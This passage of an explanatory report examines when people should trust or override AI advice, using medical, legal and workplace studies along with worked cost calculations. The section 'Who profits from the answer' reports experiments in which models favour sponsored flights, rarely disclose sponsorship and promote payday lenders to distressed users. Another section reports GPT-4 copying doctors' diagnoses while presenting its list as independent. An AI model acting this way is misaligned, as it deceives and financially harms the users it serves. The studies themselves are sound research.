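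The counts point to a different explanation. Where the AI was stronger, clinicians still corrected it, keeping 85% to 91% of their right answers, more than in two of the three successful studies. But they also kept most of their wrong answers, which did more harm because the AI was stronger. On the spinal X-rays, by contrast, the needed ratio was below 1, so even overriding at random would have done no harm.

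These were seven separate studies, five of them with simulated AI, so something other than the AI's strength may explain the difference. But all the participants were professionals judging cases in their own field, and in the four studies where they needed a ratio above 1, they didn't reach it. Non-experts would probably find it even harder.

### Lay people judging moles

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published the largest recent test of lay people on a task like this. According to the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training judged from photographs of skin whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right on 10 of them and wrong on 2.

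People were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI. If they had always copied its answer, they would have been right 83.3% of the time, so they improved by a little less than half as much as they could have. Most of their improvement was in recognising harmless moles.

The researchers gave the AI's verdict in four formats. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a plain-language explanation by GPT-4V. The table shows how much each format changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

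| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it and is not a result from the study. With the written explanation, people gain 13.4 points on the share *a* of photographs where the AI is right and lose 21.1 points on the rest. The two effects cancel when 13.4*a* = 21.1(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 21.1/(13.4 + 21.1), or 61%. This assumes that people would react the same way to an AI that was wrong more often, and that its extra mistakes would be on photographs as hard for them as those in the study. If people noticed the extra mistakes, they might trust the AI less, and the break-even point would move.

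The AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, so the written explanation's gain of 13.4 points when the AI was right outweighed its loss of 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Weighted by frequency, the net gain was 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the bare verdict. The break-even point is almost the same in every row, so the written explanation seems to have made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and done little to help them tell which it was.

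We can estimate how well these people could tell whether the AI was right by assuming that they were equally accurate on their own in both cases, and that nobody moved away from an answer they shared with the AI. Under these assumptions, those who read explanations kept about 70% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and 56% of their wrong answers when it was right. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.25, below the 2.2 they needed.

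GPT-4V wrote each explanation to support a verdict from a separate image classifier. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V might write that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but the mole showed only some of it, and Ben would not be able to tell how much is too much. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident, and newer models might explain their verdicts differently.

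They also found that people who were right only when the AI was right had been less accurate on their own (65.8%) than everybody else (72.5%). Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. Part of the link between lower accuracy and deferring comes from how the study defined deferring. Each person saw only two photographs on which the AI was wrong, and someone who ignores the AI but is right 60% of the time will get both wrong in 16% of cases, and so appear to have deferred. Deferring may also have been sensible for the weaker participants, since they ended up about as accurate as the others with the AI's help.

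The break-even point can be much lower on questions people find hard. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning questions with the option of asking a chatbot. Participants were right about 46% of the time without the chatbot, 71% when its answer was right and 31% when its answer was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The same calculation puts the break-even point at about 38%, because wrong advice lowers accuracy less for people who would usually be wrong anyway. In one of the experiments, those who opened the chat followed more than 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

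### Answering before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues found that answering before seeing an AI's verdict, rather than after, made no difference to the accuracy of people's final decisions. Deciding first is often recommended to stop the AI's answer from influencing your judgement. In the study, both groups gave an initial answer and then made a second, final decision. Among lay people, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 8.4 points higher on average for those who saw the verdict first, but this difference could be due to chance. In the published abstract, the researchers claim only that seeing the verdict first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

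In a trial with doctors, by contrast, seeing the AI's analysis first worked slightly better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first, which was statistically significant.

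One reason may be that the AI copied the doctors. When it could see the three diagnoses they had already entered, its supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

So Ben should write his answer on paper and keep it out of the chat. Nobody has shown that this will make his final decisions more accurate, and a possible drawback is that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. In all seven clinical studies above, the clinicians had answered first, and in five they kept most of their wrong answers. Writing his answer down is still useful because it adds to his record of the chatbot's answers and makes him write down his reasons. He can then give the chatbot any specific reason, such as "The landlord told me in March that he was replacing the carpet anyway," though a reason like "It seems unfair" would add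 nothing.

### Whether expertise protects against wrong advice

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and found that wrong advice from the AI hardly affected them. Xu explains in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while other people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

That is plausible, but the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease in a photograph, out of dozens of possibilities, and on their own their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. With the AI's help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians resisted its mistakes but also passed up most of its correct answers. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical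 students who did the same task and followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Other experiments have found that wrong advice does affect experienced professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

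People trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

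Zwaan and colleagues object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. They have a point, because a doctor can give advice as much scrutiny as the evidence calls for and still follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and knows that ChatGPT is right on 90% of such cases. When they disagree and she has no particular reason to doubt its answer, she is sensible to follow it. If someone then secretly corrupts half of its answers, her score will fall even though her reasoning is as good as before. To show automation bias, the trial would have needed, for example, a third group that got the same wrong suggestions from a colleague or a textbook.

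The objection affects what a hospital should do about the result, but doesn't make the result less worrying, because a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis is harmed either way. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would help if they had been careless. But if they had trusted the AI about as much as its record deserved, more scepticism would also lead them to reject correct advice, and the hospital should put its effort into a more accurate AI.

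The objection also applies to the mole study. Most of the participants had good reason to follow an AI that was right 83.3% of the time. Much of what they lost on the two photographs it got wrong came from following its advice, a policy that helped them on the other ten.

### The cost of trusting the AI too little

Underreliance is harder to notice, since someone who rejects a right answer often blames bad luck or never finds out. The best evidence comes from professionals. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions and found that they did no better on average. Yet the AI was better than roughly three quarters of them, Moehring said at an event (Wharton Human AI Research, *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*).

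The radiologists did respond to the predictions, but gave them too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent, though both came partly from the same image. Ben makes this mistake if he reads clause 9, decides that he has to pay, and then counts the agreement of a chatbot that has read the same clause as a second, independent reason.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reviews a 2024 trial of 50 physicians that found a similar waste. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Distrust may not fully explain this, because some of the doctors may not have known how to question the model. When Everett and colleagues tested a specially designed assistant on the same cases, it raised doctors' scores by 7 to 10 points.

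Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice even after hearing that it was more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. It may be weaker in lay people like Ben, but those in the mole study still missed more than half of the gain they could have had by copying the AI.

The same people showed both overreliance and underreliance in the same hour, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Telling them to trust the AI less would have reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct their mistakes, it is usually better to give each case entirely to the AI or entirely to a human. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they again report that radiologists underweight AI. For Ben, their conclusion suggests deciding in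 advance which kinds of question to leave to the chatbot, instead of deciding again with every answer.

### When a non-expert has grounds to override

The radiologists did improve when they received information about the patient that the AI did not have. Such information is also a non-expert's most promising reason to override the AI, because it requires knowledge of the situation rather than the subject. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Even an observer who is generally bad at predicting cinema visits can be right to ignore the formula.

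Suppose the chatbot tells Ben that he owes £180 for the carpet, and he then finds an email in which the landlord promised to pay for replacing it. Ben should first show the chatbot the email, preferably in a new conversation and without saying what he thinks it implies. If the answer changes, he has nothing to override. If the chatbot gives the same answer and explains why the email doesn't matter, he has less reason to override it, because the answer now takes the email into account. But if the new answer ignores or misreports the email, he has good reason not to act on that answer.

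Suppose that when Ben and the AI disagree, he finds an important missing fact behind 30% of its wrong answers, and thinks he has found one behind 3% of its right ones. That ratio of 10 is far above the 2.7 he needs. If he overrides the AI only in those cases, he does so on between 4 and 5 questions in 100 and is right about 79% of the time, which raises his overall accuracy from 80% to 82.6%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same habit would slightly lower his accuracy, because he would need a ratio of 12.7. With an AI that good, he should ask it again with the new fact and be reluctant to override the second answer.

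Something unusual about the case can also be a good reason to override the AI. In the mole study, the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but worse when symptoms were atypical or the photograph had unexpected features. A person who can't recognise a melanoma may still notice that the photograph shows something besides skin.

An error Ben can confirm himself also counts, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a quoted clause that isn't in his agreement. This comes close to the certainty that Peng and colleagues require. But he is certain only that the support for the answer is bad, and he may still owe the money for another reason. He should ask the AI again or ask an advice line before relying on his own guess, which is right only 60% of the time.

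The best override often replaces the AI's answer with someone else's. If Anna's chatbot is right 85% of the time and the nurse on the telephone line 90% of the time, with independent errors, the override ratio for the nurse's answer is 0.63. Because the ratio is below 1, Anna can go with the nurse whenever the two disagree, even if she has no sense of when the chatbot is wrong. The nurse will be right in 61% of those cases. Similarly, Ben can go with his own answer on the kinds of questions where he knows he is more accurate than the AI, as he was with repairs.

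Several common reasons for overriding are much weaker. An answer may feel wrong because it is unfamiliar, but so are most correct answers about an unfamiliar subject. Ben may remember one spectacular mistake by the chatbot, but its 20% error rate already includes that mistake. If Anna were tired, she would dislike being told to go to hospital. Her dislike is a poor reason to override the advice unless she dislikes wrong answers more often than right ones, and she has no reason to think she does.

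The housing charity can find out which reasons for overriding the chatbot are reliable. It could ask tenants who override it to record why, and later check who was right. Suppose 40 tenants overrode the chatbot and only 15 were right, so as a group they would have done better by following it. But 10 of the 12 who cited a document the chatbot had not been given were right, compared with only 5 of the 28 who said the answer felt wrong. The charity could then advise tenants to override the chatbot for the first reason but not for the second. Ben had no such record of past disagreements, so he could go only by who was surer.

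## Weighing what a wrong answer would cost

So far, this report has treated all wrong answers as equally bad. But a mistake about a headache can do far more harm than a mistake about a phone tariff, and missing an illness is worse than seeing a doctor unnecessarily. Advice that would make a person right more often can therefore still be worth refusing if it also leads to more harmful mistakes.

### When 97% is not enough

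Suppose Anna has had a cough for three weeks, and the chatbot tells her she doesn't need a doctor. Such answers are wrong 3% of the time. The fare and lost morning from seeing a doctor count as a loss of 1 unit, and a missed illness counts as a loss of 100 (all these figures are invented). She loses 0.03 × 100 = 3 units on average by staying at home, and 1 by going, assuming the doctor catches any illness. So she should go, even though 97 out of 100 people in her position don't need a doctor.

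In general, if a wrong answer has probability *p* and costs *L*, and the safe alternative costs *c*, following the answer pays only if

*p* < *c*/*L*.

Here the limit is 1/100, so Anna should stay at home only if fewer than 1% of the chatbot's reassuring answers are wrong. By the rule of three, being reasonably sure of that would take about 300 checked answers without an error. All 300 would have to be reassuring, because the chatbot's overall error rate also includes the times it sent healthy people to a doctor, as ChatGPT Health often did.

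The chatbot's answer can be informative without changing what Anna should do. Suppose 10% of people with a cough like hers need a doctor, but only 3% of those the chatbot reassures do. A 3% chance is still high enough that she should go, as she would have at 10%.

Anna can't know that a missed illness is exactly 100 times as bad as a wasted morning, but she only needs to judge whether it is more than about 33 times as bad, which is easier. At an error rate of 3%, the visit is worth it above that ratio.

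The same reasoning can favour following advice that is usually wrong. The chatbot told Anna to go to hospital with her sudden headache. If an untreated bleed would have been 1,000 times as bad for her as a wasted evening, going was worthwhile as long as the chance of a bleed was above 0.1%. She should therefore have gone even if nine out of ten people who got that answer had no bleed.

How selective Ben has to be when he overrides the AI also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The AI was right on 32 of their 44 disagreements and wrong on 12. Suppose that in all 44 cases the AI tells him to sign something and he would rather not, and that signing wrongly is five times as bad as refusing wrongly. If he always follows the AI, he signs wrongly 12 times, which is as bad as 60 wrong refusals. If he always refuses, he refuses wrongly 32 times. He should therefore refuse every time, even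 though the AI is right in 73% of the cases.

With less at stake, an error rate of 3% is no problem. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot which of two phone tariffs suits him. Comparing them himself would take an hour, which he would pay £5 to avoid. The wrong tariff would cost him an extra £10 a month, and he can switch after the first month. At a 3% error rate, following the chatbot costs him 30p on average, much less than the £5. He should follow it unless it is wrong more than half the time, when the average cost would exceed £5.

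### Whether a mistake can be undone

If the tariff came with a 24-month contract, the wrong choice would cost Ben £240. The limit would drop from 50% to about 2%, so he should spend the hour comparing tariffs. Or he could look for a version he can cancel, even if it costs a pound or two more a month, and commit to the long contract after seeing his first bill.

An error also does less harm if it shows early. Suppose 80% of the illnesses Anna might miss would produce a clear warning sign while still easy to treat, and would then do her 6 units of harm instead of 100. The average harm from a missed illness falls to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 100 = 24.8 units, and the limit rises from 1% to about 4%. Staying at home is now the better choice, but only if she recognises the sign and acts on it, so she should ask the chatbot what signs would show that its advice is wrong, and when they would appear.

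*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes an error that took months to show. A 60-year-old man wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later he went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, and the bromide in his blood was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable two weeks after he went home.

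The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what he read. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have read something true and applied it to food.

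By the time the error showed, the poisoning had also affected his judgement, and he blamed his neighbour instead of the salt. He could have kept eating ordinary salt while he asked a pharmacist, with almost no downside, so even a tiny chance of poisoning was too high.

A chatbot's mistake did much less harm in a case that a trainee doctor describes on a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog. A patient showed a chatbot some test results, and it made a dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal number. The patient then asked the doctor, who could explain what the number meant and correct the chatbot's advice. The doctor credits the chatbot with making the patient more engaged in their own care, but this is only a modest benefit, since the recommendation was misleading.

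Neither case shows how often such things happen. Doctors write up a poisoning because it is unusual, and medical journals rarely report on people who got a useful answer. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises newspaper headlines for sensationalising the bromide case.

### When there is nobody else to ask

The limit rises when the safe alternative is a greater burden. If the nearest clinic is a day's journey away and a visit counts as a loss of 10 units for Anna instead of 1, the limit for her cough rises from 1% to 10%. She should now follow the same answer she should have refused when a doctor was nearby. Many chatbot users in KFF's survey were in a similar position.

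If Anna has no doctor at all, her alternative to a chatbot is whatever else she can use. Someone who can open a chatbot can usually also open a health service's website. Such sources served people about as well as a chatbot in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, though it was done in the UK with older models. There is little evidence on how people fare where doctors are scarce, so the case for imperfect advice there rests mainly on this kind of reasoning.

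The same reasoning applies to law. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that Ben's landlord sues him for £1,000 that he doesn't owe, and Ben will lose automatically if he files no defence. With a defence drafted by a chatbot, he would win 30% of the time, but 10% of such drafts cite a nonexistent case, which would cost him £300. On average the draft is worth £300 − £30 = £270 to him. With help from a free law clinic, he would win 50% of the time, which is worth £500. Ben should go to the clinic if it has room, and use the draft if it doesn't.

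AI legal advice can include invented cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI had made up. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Law360 Canada found that self-represented people had submitted the invented cases in 87 of 111 Canadian decisions.

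Many of these people had few alternatives. In CBC's *AI ‘gone awry’ made up case law, a Manitoba court says* (2026), experts link the problem to poor access to the justice system. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford, calls it a scandal that cheap AI tools have failed so many people who can't afford a lawyer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The database can't show how often AI harms people without lawyers, because nobody knows how many of them filed AI-drafted documents without any invented cases, or how they would have done without AI. It also misses every invented case that nobody noticed.

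The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI. But other errors are harder to spot. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A judge who finds a made-up case will often say so, but may never learn that a tenant had a stronger argument.

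Ben can remove most of the risk of citing an invented case himself. If he were in the United States, he could paste each citation into Citation Lookup, a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project, to see whether the case exists. He would still have to read the case to find out whether it supports his point. He should check before he files the defence, when he can still fix a mistake by deleting a sentence.

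### One answer given to thousands of people

A human adviser who misremembers a deadline misleads a few clients, but a chatbot may give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks. This repetition matters to an organisation, even though each person's expected harm is the same as if the errors had fallen at random.

Suppose 150 of the housing charity's tenants ask its chatbot about the same deposit deadline each month, and a wrong answer costs a tenant £200. If the chatbot makes random errors in 3% of its replies, 4 or 5 tenants a month get the wrong date. The charity's advice line can correct the mistake for up to 20 tenants a month, so it can help all of them. But if the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, with a 3% chance of being wrong, usually nobody is misled, but occasionally all 150 are. The advice line could then help only 20, and the other 130 would lose a total of £26,000.

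However, a shared error is cheaper to prevent. A lawyer's check costs £30 but would save one tenant only 0.03 × £200 = £6 on average. For the charity, the same check saves 150 times as much, or £900, in the first month alone. If an error does get through, the charity can warn the other tenants after the first complaint.

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. If it seriously harmed one in a million of them each week, that would be 1,200 people. So case reports like the one about bromide would appear even if the risk to each user were tiny, and OpenAI can have good reason to fix an error that any one user could sensibly ignore.

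### Who profits from the answer

An adviser who profits from one answer will tend to give it too often, which makes that answer weaker evidence and the opposite answer stronger evidence. Suppose 20% of people with Ben's kind of toothache need a filling. A neutral assistant recommends one to 90% of those who need it and 15% of those who don't. An assistant run by a dental chain that sells fillings recommends one to 98% and 50%. (Again, the figures are invented.)

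| Assistant | Chance Ben needs a filling if it recommends one | Chance he needs one if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 60% | 2.9% |
| Run by the dental chain | 33% | 1.0% |

If the chain's assistant tells Ben that he doesn't need a filling, he can believe it more readily than if the neutral assistant told him the same thing. If it recommends a filling, he should get a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell them.

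In experiments, models often favour a company's interests when it asks them to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a travel site's assistant. The site's standing instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines. When choosing between a sponsored flight and one that cost about half as much, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to poorer ones (49%). Some models rarely disclosed the sponsorship when they brought up a sponsored flight to a user who had asked for another airline.

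A user can resist this by asking differently. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. When the user asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the figure fell to 1%. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut it to 2.4%, so the table may not have been essential. Either request works only if the assistant has access to the cheaper option and the user knows what to compare. Ben can compare fares, but he doesn't know how to compare two dentists' opinions of his tooth.

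The results were worse for people with the fewest alternatives. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The ten open models promoted them to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers didn't test whether a different request would have helped these users.

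These experiments are closer to an assistant run by a travel site or a lender than to ChatGPT, which shows its ads separately from its answers. OpenAI launched the ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised to label the ads clearly, keep them from influencing answers, and keep them away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health.

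OpenAI has since relaxed the last of these promises. In April it stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, according to the change log in its *Ad policies*. As of November, approved US advertisers can promote urgent care, medical tests, personal loans and legal services, among other things. The rules still bar ads from conversations about a person's own sensitive health condition, serious financial hardship or urgent legal trouble, so Anna shouldn't see an ad beside the advice about her headache.

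Ads do appear near less personal health questions. In July, SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, found them on 29% of the commercial healthcare questions it put to ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The questions were about things to buy, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules.

The experiments don't show that ads have changed ChatGPT's answers either, but users can't easily find out. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that without access to OpenAI's training data and methods, users can't tell whether the company has subtly tilted an answer towards a product. Outside researchers could ask the free plan and an ad-free paid plan the same shopping questions and count how often each recommends an advertiser. A difference would be a warning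 sign, though not proof, since the two plans may run different models.

It isn't clear how sceptical users are of advisers with something to sell. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't publish the measures, and unchanged trust doesn't show whether people noticed a conflict of interest. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of assistants that organisations run for their customers. Most of the research they reviewed measured whether people followed wrong advice, but few studies checked whether they doubted it first. A dental chain could learn more by comparing how often patients seek a second opinion after its assistant recommends a filling with how often they do after a human dentist recommends one.

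## Deciding who should be given AI advice: novices and experts compared

Anna and Ben can each decide whether to consult a chatbot, but an organisation has to decide who gets one. Suppose the housing charity can pay for an AI assistant for either its new volunteers or its experienced advisers. The volunteers get more questions wrong on their own, so they have more room to improve, but the advisers may benefit more from the same assistant because they are better at asking questions, choosing among suggestions and noticing mistakes.

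Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that the volunteers are right 50% of the time on their own and the advisers 85%. With the assistant, the volunteers are right on 90% of the questions it gets right and 15% of those it gets wrong, while the advisers are right on 97% and 60%. The table shows how often each group would be right with assistants of different accuracy, and the change from working alone in percentage points.

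| Assistant's accuracy | Volunteers with it | Change | Advisers with it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 75% | +25 | 90% | +5 |
| 60% | 60% | +10 | 82% | −3 |
| 40% | 45% | −5 | 75% | −10 |

The advisers catch far more of the assistant's mistakes and score higher than the volunteers in every row. But the volunteers gain more from a good assistant and lose less from a bad one, because fewer of their own answers were right. The volunteers benefit from any assistant that is right more than 47% of the time, while the advisers need one that is right more than 68%.

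This example assumes that both groups get the same answer and only have to accept or reject it. If they must choose among several suggestions or rewrite what the AI produced, the quality of what they use depends on their skill, and the experts may gain more.

### Where novices gained most

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. The assistant helped them resolve 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, and in a 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gain for novices at 34%. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because they sometimes accepted suggestions worse than their own ideas.

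Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, compared people with different levels of education. In late 2025, they had 1,174 adults in Argentina read an email from an imaginary boss, study several sources of information about a business problem, and write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. People in the less educated group had either never started a degree or other course after secondary school or had completed less than half of one.

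Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, so the gap shrank to 0.14. Less educated people with AI therefore did much better than more educated people without it. In the chat logs, the more educated group wrote more detailed requests and organised the work somewhat better, which may explain why a small gap remained.

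The task needed no specialist knowledge, so the experiment shows that AI can make up for weaker general skills in reading, reasoning and writing. It gives less evidence about whether AI can help someone who lacks knowledge of a particular field, like Ben with housing law.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave hard biology questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. These novices were right about 5% of the time with only the internet, and just over 17% of the time with several leading models from 2025.

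The study describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The share of right answers therefore rose to about three and a half times its starting level. For people who start at 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times the starting level.

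Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On one of those three, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. No experts used AI, so we can't tell from this study whether AI would have helped them more or less than it helped the novices.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Experts still outscored the novices on only one test, by 33% to 25%, and a model alone scored 49% on it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. This fits the pooled averages, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Even with AI, the novices were overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were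 right only about 45% of the time.

### Where novices gained less, or lost

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 people who ran small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food restaurants. In 2023, the researchers gave a random half of them a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide. The researchers then asked both groups about their revenue and profits four times over about two months.

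On average, the assistant made no statistically significant difference. But it made businesses that had been performing below the median do nearly 10% worse, and it may have made those above the median do over 15% better. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the loss was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Otis and colleagues (2024) argued in a February draft that the weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The published article rejects this explanation and attributes the difference to which suggestions the owners chose to implement, not to the questions they asked or the advice they received. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the weaker owners more often followed generic advice, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while the stronger ones tended to choose suggestions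 that suited their business.

The new explanation is more convincing because both groups asked about similar topics, but it is less certain than the finding that the effects differed. Access to the assistant was random, but the owners chose which advice to follow, so other differences between them may have affected their results.

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) examined how far AI can help people do someone else's job. At IG, a British financial technology firm, 78 employees planned and then wrote an article for the company's website, some of them with AI. They came from three groups: people who did this work for a living, marketing staff, and software developers and data scientists. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average scores, which IG executives awarded on a scale from 1 to 5.

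| Task | Writers | Marketing staff | Technologists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan, without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Plan, with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article, with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.38 |

AI closed the gap in planning for everyone, but it closed the gap in writing only for the marketing staff. The technologists scored 3.42 for their articles without AI, and using it didn't help them at all. Candelon and Bojinov (2026) explain in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* that the technologists often made the AI's text worse by editing it. They treated the articles like technical documents, shortening them too much and cutting the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist said, "I added random stuff to make it more ‘marketing.’"

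With 78 people divided among three jobs, with and without AI, each average comes from only about 13 people. That is too few to show that the marketing staff matched the writers, since the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The technologists' shortfall is larger, but neither account gives a score for the AI's article before anyone edited it. That score would show whether the technologists would have done better to leave the article unedited.

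Experts can also lose from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group with the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. About half of them worked on developing a new shoe, a task that suited the model. Those with AI did much better work, and the consultants who had done worse on an earlier task improved the most. Part of that pattern is probably chance, because some people who did badly on the first task would have improved on the second without help.

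The others worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to mislead the model. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed, but notes from interviews included details that changed the conclusion. Consultants without AI gave the right recommendation 84.5% of the time. Those with AI were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also got a short introduction to using it were right 60% of the time. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the introduction helped.

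These were highly trained people doing their own kind of work, and their performance fell about as much as that of the advisers in the bottom row of the first table, or more. Graders who didn't know the right answer also rated recommendations from consultants with AI as clearer and more persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who reviews such work may therefore approve more mistakes than before.

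### What separates the two groups of results

The experiments differ in what people had to do with the AI's output, how old the model was, and how well the model could do the task. The table compares them.

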